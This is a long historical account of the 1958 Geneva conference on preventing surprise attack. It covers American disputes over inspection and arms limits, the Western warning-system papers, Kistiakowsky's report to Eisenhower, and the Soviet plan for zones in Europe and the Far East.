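The officers' fear of being drawn in came from the test-detection conference. When told that the November talks would be purely technical and that politicians would decide everything later, they answered that they had been told the same before the talks on nuclear tests. American policy before those talks was to stop testing only as part of a broad programme that included monitoring, control of nuclear material for weapons and the eventual abolition of nuclear weapons. On 22 August, the day after the experts finished their work, Eisenhower offered to negotiate an end to testing and to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began. The officers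 complained that world opinion had forced the United States to stop testing before it had any system for inspecting the other side.

They had good grounds for this fear. By January 1959 new measurements had shown that the experts' estimates were too optimistic. Dulles nevertheless told his advisers that the United States would be "in a very bad posture" if it abandoned a report from talks it had initiated, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*. Farley replied that the estimates were not binding and that only the principle that inspectors must check suspicious tremors on the spot was. The distinction was fair, but he made it because a technical finding had become politically difficult to drop.

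The Chiefs had the same worry in March, when the State Department asked about inspection under the Rapacki Plan. According to the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, they opposed discussing the details with Polish officials, mainly for security reasons but also because such talks might make the plan look more valuable to world opinion.

But a narrow agenda was a poor way to avoid political commitments. The test-detection conference had kept strictly to methods of detection, and the political commitment followed anyway. If experts agreed on how to inspect central Europe, governments would come under the same pressure to let the inspectors in. The CIA's *Probable Soviet Positions at a Technical Conference* (1958), dated 9 September, suggested that the Soviet side might want the experts to agree on a system for central Europe because the West would then find it hard to refuse the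 zone in later negotiations.

The Chiefs' position makes more sense if they objected much less to a commitment to inspection than to a commitment to limits. The government's security policy directed officials to seek, "with particular urgency", an international system to inspect and regulate armed forces. It also mentioned that inspectors inside the Soviet Union would be valuable for intelligence. Minshull thought the Chiefs wanted to base the Geneva talks on this intelligence value alone. Byers had tried to remove the whole policy statement from the delegation's instructions, but everyone else at the meeting voted against him.

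### The October compromise

Minshull thought the Chiefs would probably take the matter to Eisenhower, and suggested inviting Gordon Gray, the President's national security adviser, to hear the arguments early. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* shows that Killian told Eisenhower he might have to decide the matter himself. Eisenhower wanted the study to begin with areas where action could limit or remove the danger of surprise attack, and only then ask how observation or inspection could help. This order suited the State Department better than it suited the Chiefs, but Eisenhower did not rule on the dispute.

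Dulles, McElroy and Killian formed the committee in charge of policy on surprise attack. On 8 October Gray proposed that the same three also take over policy on nuclear tests, and Dulles agreed, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation With Mr. Gordon Gray* (1958). Later that month a larger group discussed both subjects, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records the main speakers' positions.

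Christian Herter, the under secretary of state, asked whether the delegation should be completely barred from discussing how limits on weapons would affect surprise attack. He said nobody at State wanted to discuss specific numbers. Quarles replied that any talk of the protection limits could offer would let the Soviet side bring up all its old proposals, such as "ban the bomb". This would "sow the seeds of destruction of the Conference" and put the United States at a propaganda disadvantage. He accepted that disarmament with inspection would make the country safer, but did not want this conference to discuss it.

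Killian said that every technical analysis he had seen found little value in more observation of missiles. Quarles answered only that he thought it would have some value. Both could have been right, but Quarles had not explained how inspection alone would deal with missiles, the weapon that worried everyone most.

William Foster, who would lead the delegation, had been deputy secretary of defense under President Truman and had helped direct the Gaither Panel. He looked for wording that both departments could accept. He said that he had never liked the word "limitation" and that the experts could speak of percentages, or of "minimum cuts" and "substantial cuts". John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested assuming that neither side had any missiles and working upwards, so that nobody would have to propose a reduction.

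Quarles was willing to let the experts consider a range of conditions, provided that they did not discuss the value of agreeing on any of them. In a hypothetical case, the experts could compare how well inspectors could watch 50 missile sites and 500, but could not say that governments would be safer if they agreed to stop at 50. But a government has little use for the comparison unless it can also consider whether such a limit would make it safer.

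Herter argued that a delegation under tight restrictions could not explore Soviet thinking and would look bad in public. He also said he would be surprised if the talks got past the first two sections of the agenda, which came before any mention of limits. Killian wanted the delegation to have flexibility. Irwin also attended. He had signed the August report calling for limits and had since become an assistant secretary of defense, but the record shows him speaking only about nuclear tests.

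Quarles then offered a compromise. The delegation could study the effects of limits while preparing for the conference. If it felt it had to discuss them in Geneva, it would first ask the committee of three for instructions. The others more or less agreed, and the State Department said it would redraft the agenda.

Under this arrangement Foster could ask permission to discuss limits, but one of the three people considering his request would be McElroy, whose department had opposed the idea. In January Foster told Dulles that it would be useless to resume the talks on this "narrow technical-military basis".

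The same meeting also discussed the nuclear test negotiations, due to begin on 31 October, and there Quarles took the opposite line. He said the Defense Department believed that a test ban separate from other disarmament would harm the United States, and he wanted the treaty itself to require progress on disarmament. Each side demanded a link to disarmament for the agreement it disliked. The department wanted one for a test ban but refused to let experts connect disarmament with surprise attack, while the Soviet government sought a test ban on its own and insisted that measures against surprise attack come with disarmament.

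### Why the test-detection conference was a poor model

Quarles thought the West had won a propaganda victory at the test-detection conference by resisting Soviet efforts to make it political. Herbert Scoville, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, gives some support for this in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. He writes that the Soviet delegation spent the first two days trying to make the West promise to stop testing if the experts succeeded. When the Western delegation refused, the Soviet delegates asked for a day's delay, evidently to get instructions, and then accepted a technical agenda.

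But firmness worked, because the Soviet government wanted an agreed report and kept making concessions to get one. The Western scientists first estimated that a worldwide network would need about 650 stations to identify explosions as small as one kiloton, while the Soviet side proposed 100. When the West suggested designing the network for five kilotons instead, its estimate fell to 160–170 stations and the Soviet figure rose to 130. Just before the conference ended, the Soviet delegation accepted the Western figure, which meant 15 to 20 stations on Soviet territory, each with at least 30 staff. It also accepted the principle of inspecting the sites of suspicious tremors.

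The officials who met in October knew about this motive. Gray asked whether the experts could have reached agreement without a political decision in Moscow, and the group generally agreed that Moscow had made one. No one seems to have asked what would happen in November if Moscow had not made one about surprise attack.

Agreement was also easier on test detection because the experts could check claims against measurements. The Soviet scientists at first relied on theory to claim that instruments could pick up the sound of an explosion at very long range. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 measurements from real tests and showed that the true ranges were much shorter. After some debate, the Soviet side accepted the Western text with small changes. Experts on surprise attack might agree on how sharp a photograph a camera could take from a given height, but they had no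 similar record of what governments do in the days before they attack.

The surprise attack talks also differed from the test talks in how much military secrecy was at stake. The CIA analysts pointed out in September that the test talks had dealt with a narrow subject, had served a goal the Soviet Union had long pursued, and had required neither side to disclose military information. A seismic station can operate without information about where bombers and missiles are, but inspectors looking for signs of an attack need those locations, and their reports would give the other side a list of targets.

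Even the test-detection conference ran into trouble when a method might also be useful for spying, a difficulty that almost every item at a conference on surprise attack would raise. Soviet delegates held up agreement for several weeks over using aircraft to collect radioactive dust. They gave in when the text provided that each country would use its own planes over its own territory, with foreign observers on board. A Saturday meeting about detecting explosions at very high altitude was supposed to last a few minutes but ran from ten in the morning until after eight in the evening. It ended without agreement, partly because the Soviet side was wary of the radio equipment the West proposed. The West dropped its demand over the weekend.

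Many people outside the two governments still hoped to repeat the success. The assembly of the Council of Europe asked governments to extend the experts' method to other parts of disarmament, such as preventing surprise attack. UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld also recommended the technical approach, but only for subjects that left room for study "of a non-political nature". The CIA analysts thought surprise attack was not such a subject, because measures against it covered practically the whole of disarmament.

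### The Soviet notes

CIA analysts predicted on 9 September that the Soviet side would treat protection against surprise attack as inseparable from cutting forces and eliminating certain weapons. They thought it might even intend to make the talks political from the start. The Soviet government linked the two issues in a note to Washington on 15 September and did so again on 1 November. The American embassy in Moscow replied on 7 November with a note that covered, among other things, who would attend. The Soviet government answered on 10 November, the day the conference opened.

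The CIA's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958), a set of translated Soviet broadcasts, includes the text of the note. The Soviet government wanted the experts to recommend practical measures against surprise attack combined with "certain steps in the sphere of disarmament", and said that considering the problem without those steps was useless. It added that this had been its position since Khrushchev's letter of 2 July, and Khrushchev had indeed written then that control measures should be combined with definite steps towards disarmament.

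The Americans therefore had plenty of warning. When they decided in October that the delegation would need permission to discuss limits, they already had Khrushchev's letter, the September note and an accurate forecast from their intelligence service. Herter went ahead because the Soviet Union had asked for the talks and both countries had an interest in reducing the danger. He probably also hoped that Soviet experts would settle down to technical work after some political speeches, as they had in July.

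A second CIA paper, of 20 October, predicted that the Soviet side would concentrate on long-range bombers, because the United States depended on them more than the Soviet Union did. The analysts expected arguments about a deranged pilot or a bomb dropped by accident. On 10 November a Moscow radio commentator warned of what an irresponsible American airman might do, and mentioned an atomic bomb that had already fallen from an American plane onto American soil. The argument suited Soviet propaganda, but it also had some merit. A rule keeping armed bombers on the ground would prevent accidents in flight, which an inspector watching a bomber take off on a routine patrol could not do.

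### Opening day

The United States, Britain, France, Canada and Italy represented NATO at the conference, and the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Albania represented the Warsaw Pact. Vasily Kuznetsov, the first deputy foreign minister who had met Dulles in May, led the Soviet delegation. Of the 19 people the Soviet note listed for the Warsaw Pact, 11 held military rank. The American delegation included the scientists Kistiakowsky and Wiesner. The Soviet side had also brought scientists, including a Nobel Prize winner, to the test-detection conference, but in November it sent a senior diplomat and generals, who were better suited to discussing the balance of forces than the performance of cameras.

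Kuznetsov said the experts should draft practical measures that governments could take at once, but then said that reliable measures were possible only if governments banned nuclear weapons completely and destroyed their stocks, closed their bases on foreign territory, and reduced their conventional forces. Those conditions would have taken years to meet, so they fit poorly with his call for immediate action. They also went much further than the "certain steps" in his government's note. If the Soviet government wanted only certain steps, it might have settled for a cap on missiles or a rule about where bombers could fly, but Foster could not find out without first asking Washington.

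According to Moscow radio, Foster did not mention disarmament, tried to keep attention on technical matters, and described the meeting as a conference of technical experts. He also insisted on speaking of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack, where Kuznetsov spoke of "preventing" it. The broadcast was hostile, but its description matches Foster's instructions. The CIA's *Participation in Geneva Surprise Attack Discussions* (1958) shows that the American delegation's own papers carried the heading "technical discussions on the problem of surprise attack".

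Whether the task was described as preventing an attack or reducing the danger of one affected what the experts would have to discuss. Observers could reduce the danger by making it harder to prepare an attack in secret, but they could not prevent an attack by a government that was willing to be seen. Kistiakowsky's group had concluded that prevention would take extensive disarmament. If the experts accepted prevention as their task, they would have had trouble keeping disarmament out of the discussion, while inspection alone could be enough to reduce the danger.

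The conference's formal name favoured the Soviet wording. Sobolev (1959), in *Question of Measures to Prevent Surprise Attack*, a letter to the UN secretary-general, gave it as a conference of experts to study "possible measures which might be helpful in preventing surprise attack" and to report to governments. But this cautious phrase leaves open whether the measures include disarmament, so the two governments had agreed to hold a conference without agreeing on its subject.

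The delegations held their second private meeting on 12 November to discuss the agenda. The Press' *Two Geneva Meetings* (1958) reported that observers feared a "double deadlock", because the nuclear test negotiations, which had opened in Geneva on 31 October, were also stuck on their agenda. The test negotiators had not agreed on what to discuss first, even though they already had an agreed technical report.

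The ten delegations never agreed on an agenda. When they adjourned on 18 December, the N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva* described them as deadlocked over it since the first day. Minshull had suggested in September that the two sides need not agree on what inspectors should watch, as long as each could raise the subjects that interested it. The delegations eventually did something close to this, with each side submitting papers on the subjects it had come to discuss.

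## November and December 1958: the Western plans for watching aircraft, missiles and troops

The Western experts tabled papers on how inspectors could watch aircraft, missiles and troops for signs of an attack. The main papers fill about 70 pages of *Documents on Disarmament*, a published collection of diplomatic texts. As instructed, the experts wrote about inspection and left out limits on forces. According to Goodpaster's record of a later meeting with Eisenhower, Kistiakowsky, who had helped table the papers, told the president that the papers asserted the value of an inspection system while he was privately growing more worried about it. The American missile specialists wrote down their own doubts on 15 December, three days before the delegations went home.

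### What inspectors would look for

Warning of a bomber attack was the easiest kind for an inspection system to improve. In June 1957 the CIA (1957) had estimated that the Soviet Union could probably launch up to 300 long-range aircraft at once without giving American intelligence any grounds for a warning. An observer beside each runway would make such a launch much harder to hide. But if the 300 bombers flew from thirty bases and observers covered only twenty, about 100 could still leave unseen. The CIA's analysts also thought that a warning would depend on how fast Soviet preparations seemed to be moving and whether military and non-military signs pointed the same way, so an inspector's report would be only one of the signs to consider.

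Massing troops for an attack takes longer than preparing aircraft or missiles, so observers have more time to report it. If each division fills fifty trains with its men, tanks and ammunition, moving ten divisions takes a week on three railway lines that each carry 24 trains a day. An observer at a junction could send his report by ordinary post and it would still arrive in time to be useful. Divisions already stationed near the border need much less preparation, so watching the railways works best against a large build-up.

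Inspectors could give at most half an hour's warning of a missile attack. The draft agenda for the conference included acoustic and infra-red detection, which Minshull wanted the experts to treat as general techniques and not only as ways of detecting rocket launches. Acoustic instruments detect the noise of a launch, but sound travels only about 20 kilometres a minute. A microphone 100 kilometres from the launcher would register the launch five minutes late, and one 1,000 kilometres away would register it after an intercontinental missile had landed. The delay hadn't mattered for detecting nuclear tests, because nobody needs to know about a test within the hour. Infra-red instruments detect the heat of the exhaust almost instantly, but cloud or the horizon can block their view. Both kinds of instrument would have to be fairly close to the launcher, so somebody would first have to know where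 it was.

The draft agenda also listed space vehicles as a possible means of surprise attack. Minshull thought it unreasonable to design inspections for a weapon the United States did not have. He suggested that the experts instead point out that the inspection system might have to change as weapons changed. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, described a never-ending race between devices for detecting weapons and devices for hiding them, in which the advantage could shift between them.

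### One report from a missile site

In their memorandum to Wiesner of 15 December, a copy of which the CIA later released, the American missile specialists called timely communication "the essential ingredient" of a missile warning system. They wrote that its feasibility, reliability and effectiveness had been in dispute throughout their work. Before any further talks, they wanted extensive practical trials of the various methods to support the statement that "it is technically feasible to provide ballistic missile early warning". The Western side was therefore advocating inspection in Geneva before anyone had tested the communications on which missile warning most depended.

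They were worried because an intercontinental missile would reach the United States only thirty minutes after a foreign observer at a launching site in Siberia saw it take off.

| Step | Minutes needed | Minutes since launch |
|---|---|---|
| The observer decides that this is not an announced test and encodes a report | 2 | 2 |
| A radio operator gets the report through to a regional centre | 3 | 5 |
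| The centre checks that the report is genuine and asks other posts what they have seen | 4 | 9 |
| The centre sends its own message to Washington, where clerks decode it | 2 | 11 |
| Duty officers compare it with other evidence and reach the President | 4 | 15 |

A radio signal crosses 8,000 kilometres in less than a tenth of a second, so people cause almost all of the delay. The President has fifteen minutes left to decide what to do and get the bombers off the ground. If the first radio channel fails and the operator needs ten more minutes to find another, the President has only five. An intermediate-range missile can reach a European capital in fifteen minutes, so it would arrive at the same time as the report.

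Dropping the checks would save eight of the fifteen minutes, but every false alarm would then go straight to the President. If 300 posts each report once an hour, the centre receives about 2.6 million reports a year. Even if only one report in a million mistakenly announced a launch, there would be two or three false alarms a year.

After the conference, *Letter From Killian to Herter* forwarded a memorandum in which the President's Science Advisory Committee raised the same problem. The scientists wrote that nobody had worked out how the centres would handle the data or pass it to the people who had to decide. They warned that a false alarm could increase tension, which the inspection system was meant to reduce.

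The inspection system also needed a way to authenticate messages, because a host country about to start a war could have its soldiers seize a post and send reassuring messages in the inspectors' names. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack had attached to its August report a CIA statement on procedures for authenticating messages from inspectors in the Soviet Union, but the science advisers still listed the subject as needing study.

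Soldiers could also cut the telephone lines and jam the radios. Washington might then treat silence as a warning, but radios break down in peacetime too. If each of 300 posts lost contact once a year, some post would fall silent nearly every day. The sudden silence of fifty posts would be much more alarming, but a magnetic storm could also cause that by disrupting shortwave radio across the whole far north. An inspection system could probably cope with these problems if its designers had measured how often each kind of failure happened, but in December 1958 they had no such measurements.

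### Finding the launchers

Observers can watch a launching site only after someone has found it. The missile specialists had ready information on the technical characteristics of cameras and other search equipment, but they were much less sure how reliably aerial search could find the various types of missile site, or how reliably later flights could verify what was there. They recommended testing the techniques on missile sites and other ground installations.

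The scale of the search depends on whether the missiles move. The Soviet Union covered about 22.4 million square kilometres. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour and photographing a strip 20 kilometres wide would cover 16,000 square kilometres an hour, so photographing the whole country once would take 1,400 flying hours. Twenty aircraft flying seven hours a day could do it in ten days if there were no cloud, and then people would have to examine the pictures. That is quick enough to find a concrete launching pad, which takes months to build, but a launcher on a lorry or a railway wagon could be hundreds of kilometres away before anyone had looked at the photograph.

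American intelligence did not know enough about Soviet deployment plans to determine whether the missiles would be fixed or mobile. The specialists wrote that this had caused them considerable difficulty in devising a system comprehensive enough for both. They could station observers at fixed missile sites, but mobile missiles would require repeated searches or observers who travelled with the launchers.

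The Western experts therefore needed to know a good deal about the Soviet missile force before they could design inspections to learn more about it. Soviet experts could have supplied this information, but according to Kistiakowsky they treated long-range missiles as a special area not open to discussion in Geneva. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, a later survey of Soviet missiles, reported new evidence about test firings and the characteristics of the intercontinental missile, but still found serious gaps in what was known about production and deployment.

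The missile specialists also asked for a detailed study of the subject their delegation could not discuss. They wrote that if adequate communications proved impossible, limits on missiles and some related disarmament "may be the only answer". They suggested that governments might also agree on "inhibitors", restrictions on what crews did at launching sites, and that resident observers could monitor these restrictions.

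For instance, an observer who saw crews fuelling a missile without the agreed notice could report it before the launch, when a fifteen-minute delay hardly matters. Zacharias's panel had disliked such rules in the summer. The missile specialists did not answer its objections, but they had spent weeks trying to make a warning system work without such rules, and they may have found that doing without them was worse.

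They listed other questions that nobody had studied enough: how much the inspections would affect American security, how a ban on nuclear weapons or the proposed inspection zones would change the missile problem, what it would all cost, and whether governments would accept it.

### *Aviation Week* and the allies

The memorandum's second half covered how the missile group had worked. The specialists complained that many people in Washington had taken a "passing" interest in missiles, which had led to too much general talk about systems that had little to do with the problem. Some of those they worked with lacked the security clearances to discuss key points, and nobody had drawn up a clear chart of responsibilities. They could have used one more missile engineer, although they thought the group's small size had helped it meet its deadlines.

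The missile experts of the five Western powers did not meet as a group until 25 November, fifteen days after the conference opened. The Americans found the allied members sensible and easy to work with, though none of them had direct experience of missiles. The Americans admitted that their allies might have felt left out of the drafting, and noted that the tight schedule had kept "nationalistic quibbling" to a minimum.

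Secrecy made the work awkward, particularly with the French and Italians, who realised that the Americans were not being fully candid about their own missiles or what they knew of Soviet ones. The specialists therefore took many of the technical details from *Aviation Week*, an American trade magazine. They believed this had worked, since it let them show their allies figures without confirming anything secret. But it also left allied governments endorsing a missile paper without seeing the best evidence behind it. Anyone could read a good deal about American missiles in a magazine at a time when the CIA could not say whether Soviet missiles would be fixed or mobile.

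The group never held working sessions with the Soviet experts. The specialists wrote that for such sessions it would probably have needed a good hand computer, graph paper, logarithm tables and some technical reference books, because technical facilities in Geneva were limited.

### What inspection would expose

Kistiakowsky came home with a more basic objection. He told Eisenhower, Killian and Goodpaster that he had grown more concerned about the hazards of inspection to the United States as the talks went on. Inspectors would learn in detail where American forces were, how ready they were, and how the United States protected the forces it would use to strike back. If the system then failed to give warning, the Soviet Union would have gained a great net advantage. He thought this danger was especially great with ballistic missiles and supersonic aircraft, because they left so little time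 to act on a warning.

Another example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. A country moves 50 groups of bombers among 200 airfields so that an enemy never knows which fields are occupied. The enemy has 100 missiles, each with an even chance of destroying its target. Without inspectors, the enemy has to guess. If it fires one missile at each of 100 airfields, about 25 groups will be in the target area and 12 or 13 of them will be destroyed, leaving about 37. With inspectors, it knows where all 50 groups are and can fire two missiles at each, so only 12 or 13 survive.

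In return, the inspection system may give a warning. If a timely warning saves all 50 bomber groups and a failed one saves none, the system must work in two attacks out of three just to leave the defender with as many bombers, on average, as it would have without inspection. If the warning works half the time, an average of 25 groups survive, and the defender would have been safer keeping its secrets.

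The example makes inspection look somewhat worse than it was. The Soviet Union could already learn the location of most American bases from maps and newspapers, so inspectors would mainly have added day-to-day details of readiness and protection. An attacker also could not be sure that the warning would fail, and that risk might deter it. But Kistiakowsky's point still holds, because inspectors would give the other side information every day, while the warning would have to work on the day of an attack.

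The August report had mentioned this danger only briefly, in a statement that the risk of telling inspectors too much had to be balanced against the risk of hidden weapons. Its finding that the United States would gain more from equal access is consistent with Kistiakowsky's warning. The United States would have learned more in peacetime, but in a war the information would have helped whichever side fired first.

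The President's Science Advisory Committee expanded on this last point. It considered an American surprise attack extremely improbable, and concluded that the United States had to be careful that inspection did not make a Soviet attack more effective without providing enough extra warning to compensate. Soviet planners could make the same argument more strongly about their own country, since they relied more on secrecy and had no reason to assume American restraint. According to the N.Z. Press Association, Kuznetsov complained on the last day that Western control posts on Soviet soil would gather military information. Kistiakowsky had come to fear much the same thing about Soviet inspectors in America.

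### Joining inspection to limits

Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that both the scientists and the military men in the group had come to feel that the only fruitful approach was to combine inspection with arms limitation. This is stronger evidence than the August report because the Chiefs had wanted the delegation to discuss inspection alone, but officers who had spent weeks trying to make inspection work by itself now agreed with the scientists.

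His main reason was time. A limit would reduce the threat directly, so American safety would no longer depend on "split-second warning", and inspectors would have ample time to check that forces had come down to the agreed level and stayed there. A missile count could usually arrive ten days late without harm, whereas under the earlier timetable a message that arrived ten minutes late could be a disaster. He suggested limits on the number of aircraft in the air at once, the total number of missiles, and the number of submarines on station (at sea within range of their targets).

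Slower inspection could also give the other side less help in aiming its weapons. Inspectors who only had to confirm the number of bombers could report it after the bombers had moved. Kistiakowsky did not make this argument to Eisenhower, but the science advisers came close to it. They wanted monitoring arrangements that would tend to protect each side's retaliatory force even if the early warning failed, and called devising them "an even more difficult problem" than the rest.

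Kistiakowsky said the group had seen no way to monitor an attack by submarines armed with missiles. He suggested a limit on the number of submarines on station. Inspectors could not check this limit by finding submarines at sea, but they could have counted them in port. If a country owns twenty submarines and inspectors see fifteen in harbour, no more than five can be on station. The method is demanding because it requires access to every port and a reliable figure for the total.

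Limits also create the risk of cheating. The science advisers thought that monitoring should be especially strict where inspection was the only way to detect a violation and where the violator could change the balance of power before anyone noticed. A cap on missiles met both conditions. Kistiakowsky's proposal would therefore require inspectors to be very thorough, though they would no longer need to be fast.

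### Eisenhower's answer

Eisenhower said he had "never been wedded" to inspection against surprise attack, apart from his Open Skies proposal. He particularly doubted the importance of the far north, which he regarded as only an area of passage, although he had personally offered Khrushchev an inspection zone there the previous April.

Eisenhower accepted the difficulties Kistiakowsky described, then asked what the United States should do instead. He saw little hope for a world that put everything into armaments, military technology and secrecy. He wanted an inspection system for nuclear tests partly because it might make a second system possible. Kistiakowsky had been asking whether inspection would make the United States safer on the day of an attack, while Eisenhower was thinking about where the arms race would lead if the two countries never began inspections.

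Eisenhower also defended aerial inspection on military grounds, arguing that it could show where large forces were concentrated and how ready they were. Even a government planning a massive surprise attack would have to prepare troops to move into the devastated areas if it wanted to secure the results, he said, and "these we could see". This is a good argument about an enemy that wants to conquer territory, but a much weaker one about an enemy that strikes because it fears being struck first, since that enemy needs only to destroy the other side's bombers and missiles and can leave its army in barracks.

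The two men also differed over how soon the danger would arrive. Kistiakowsky believed that the Soviet Union already had a working force of long-range missiles, though Killian pointed out that this contradicted the best American intelligence. Kistiakowsky had formed his impression in Geneva, where the Soviet experts treated such missiles as central to their whole defence and refused to discuss them. Their refusal was poor evidence, because a government with very few missiles has at least as much reason to keep the number secret. Eisenhower was willing to believe that the force existed but questioned its size and accuracy. He said that whatever damage it did, the Soviet Union would still face destruction in return, and that its leaders would need at least a few years to build enough missiles to stop fearing retaliation.

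### Proposals for practice and further study

Kistiakowsky told the President that everything so far had been done on paper. He wanted a high-level task force under the Joint Chiefs of Staff to carry out monitoring and inspection, run manoeuvres against various combinations of forces and develop a doctrine from the results. Eisenhower thoroughly agreed. Killian recalled that the American group in Geneva had proposed a small pilot system inside the United States to test its plans. Such a trial needed no Soviet consent and could have shown how long reports took to reach Washington and how often posts lost contact, but not how Soviet officials would treat the inspectors.

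The Americans had also found themselves less well prepared than the other side. Kistiakowsky said that a high-powered Soviet group had worked on disarmament since the end of the Second World War, and that Soviet delegates instantly saw the weak points of Western proposals. Killian asked for permanent study groups under a standing committee of senior officials, and Eisenhower agreed to that too. The science advisers wanted the work placed outside any single department because they thought one department's study would necessarily be slanted. They also wanted a full-time director, a budget and contracts for research bodies such as the RAND Corporation, which worked for the Air Force.

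The advisers had a practical reason to look for simpler schemes. Comprehensive inspection seemed to require tens of thousands of people, including support staff, while the test-detection stations planned for Soviet territory could have run with a few hundred. To save staff, the advisers suggested random sampling, in which inspectors visit a few sites picked by chance.

Sampling detects widespread violations more reliably than small ones. If inspectors visit ten of 200 sites at random and half the sites are breaking a rule, the chance that they miss every violator is less than one in 1,000. If only five sites are breaking it, they miss all five about 77 per cent of the time. Repeated visits would improve the odds, provided the violators could not move their weapons between visits. Sampling suits the checking of limits, where a violation lasts for weeks, but it is little use for warning of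 a missile attack, because an inspector would have to be at the right site in the right half-hour.

The advisers were less certain what to do with plans for inspection alone. The Soviet delegates in Geneva had been unalterably opposed even to discussing them. The advisers wanted the government to find out whether such plans would harm the Soviet Union as much as its delegates implied. If so, officials would have to decide whether the United States still gained politically from proposing them at conferences or whether to drop them.

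## 28 November 1958: the Soviet plan for limited zones in Europe and the Far East

The Soviet delegates refused to discuss the Western plans, which covered only inspection, but on 28 November 1958 they submitted their own plan in a government statement on measures to prevent surprise attack. Moscow still stood by the statement after the conference, citing it for its position on the substance of the problem in a note of 10 January 1959 that Sobolev forwarded to the United Nations.

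*The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) describes the plan as essentially an expansion of the Rapacki Plan and of Bulganin's offer of November 1956. In Europe, aircraft would photograph a zone reaching 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the two alliances. A second zone would cover eastern Siberia and the western half of the United States. The Soviet government had offered two similar zones in April 1957, but it now added Iran, Japan and Okinawa, a Japanese island that the United States governed and used as a base. This addressed Zorin's complaint of August 1957 that bases in Japan had been left out, though all three additions were on the Western side.

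The statement also gave the first details of the control posts that Moscow had been proposing since 1955. There would be 28 on Warsaw Pact territory, including six in the Soviet Union. Another 54, including six in the United States, would be in the countries of NATO and of CENTO, a Western-backed alliance that included Turkey and Iran. The posts would be at railway junctions, major ports and main roads. Each side would send three or four officers to each post, and the host country would supply the service staff and the chief.

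The plan would have placed nearly twice as many posts on Western territory as on Eastern territory, but the West also had about twice as many member states, so both sides would have had roughly three posts per country. The small size of the staff was a more serious weakness. Six posts with three or four Western officers each would have put 18 to 24 Western observers in the whole of the Soviet Union, whereas the test-detection stations planned there would have had several hundred staff.

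Even so, three officers working eight-hour shifts could watch a railway around the clock. On a line carrying 24 military trains a day, the officer on duty would see about one an hour. Soviet railways also used a wider gauge than Polish ones, so troops travelling west by rail had to change trains, or have the wheels changed, at the frontier. Observers at a transfer yard there would have been hard to deceive about a large troop movement.

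According to Clemens and Griffiths, Moscow made clear that the posts would be of little use without steps to reduce the concentration of forces in central Europe. It proposed reducing the foreign armies stationed in European countries and wanted neither part of Germany to keep "modern types of weapons of mass destruction". These conditions were much narrower than those Kuznetsov had set out on the opening day and much closer to the "certain steps" in the Soviet notes. The nuclear restriction was narrower than the Rapacki Plan, which would also have applied to Poland and Czechoslovakia.

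### Measuring the European zone

The zone's reach can be calculated from a map, though the Soviet statement does not give these figures. The main road and railway from Hanover to Berlin entered East Germany near Helmstedt, at about 52.2° North and 11° East. One degree of longitude is 68 kilometres wide at that latitude, so 800 kilometres is a little under 12 degrees. Measured from this crossing point, the zone ends due west at 0.7° West, between Bedford and Northampton in England, and due east at 22.8° East, in eastern Poland.

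| City west of the border | Distance from Helmstedt | City east of the border | Distance from Helmstedt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 490 km | Berlin | 160 km |
| Paris | 720 km | Prague | 330 km |
| London | 770 km | Warsaw | 680 km |
| | | Brest, on the Soviet frontier | 860 km |
| | | Minsk | 1,110 km |
| | | Moscow | 1,770 km |

The western half of the zone contains West Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, much of France and south-eastern England. The eastern half contains East Germany, Czechoslovakia and nearly all of Poland. The eastern half includes no Soviet territory and stops about 60 kilometres short of the Soviet Union on the line through Helmstedt.

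Elsewhere the zone includes a little Soviet territory. Measured from the Baltic end of the inner German border, 800 kilometres reaches the Kaliningrad region and the coasts of Lithuania and Latvia. If the dividing line continues south along the border between West Germany and Czechoslovakia, the zone also includes a corner of Ukraine around Lviv. Together these areas cover roughly 100,000 square kilometres, or about half of 1 per cent of the Soviet Union. London and Paris are inside the zone, and Moscow is nearly 1,000 kilometres beyond its edge.

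The zone Stassen had proposed inside the American government in December 1957 was only about 100 kilometres wider along the same line, but it lay further east. It ran from 550 kilometres west of Helmstedt, leaving out Paris and London, to 1,160 kilometres east of it, beyond Minsk. About 300 kilometres of that was Soviet territory.

The Soviet government had offered more in April 1957, when it proposed a European zone reaching 25° East. The new zone stopped about 150 kilometres short of that and was again measured from the dividing line, a method the United States had already rejected. The two sides were therefore further apart on the European boundaries in November 1958 than they had been eighteen months earlier.

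How much warning such a zone can give depends on how fast an attacker crosses it. With rough speeds for a military train, a jet bomber and an intercontinental missile that flies 8,000 kilometres in half an hour, the times are:

| | Speed | Time to cross 800 km |
|---|---|---|
| Military train | 30 km/h | 27 hours |
| Jet bomber | 800 km/h | 1 hour |
| Intercontinental missile | 16,000 km/h | 3 minutes |

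A Soviet army coming from behind the frontier would have to travel past foreign observers for about a day, but bombers could take off from Soviet airfields without observers. An intercontinental missile did not have to cross the European zone, since the short route to the United States runs over the Arctic, and its range was five times the zone's full width. Neither zone covered the site in Kazakhstan from which the Soviet Union had launched its satellites, which was about 3,000 kilometres east of the European zone's edge and far west of eastern Siberia. Even a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres could hit London from a launcher more than 300 kilometres inside the Soviet Union.

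### The case for starting in central Europe

These figures weaken the case for the zone only if it was meant to warn of a surprise nuclear attack. Clemens and Griffiths conclude that the Soviet proposals appeared to be aimed more at preventing a local war that might escalate. Stassen said in 1957 that Soviet leaders feared this kind of war most.

Central Europe was the right place to start inspection aimed at preventing that kind of war. Moscow radio, in a broadcast the CIA translated, justified the zone by saying that both alliances had their main forces there. Suppose a shooting incident on the road to Berlin leads one side to move up two divisions as a precaution. If the other side can see that only two are moving, and that no trains are bringing more from the east, it has less reason to send ten. A satellite photograph of a missile base in Kazakhstan, which no one could yet take, would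 not have helped with that decision.

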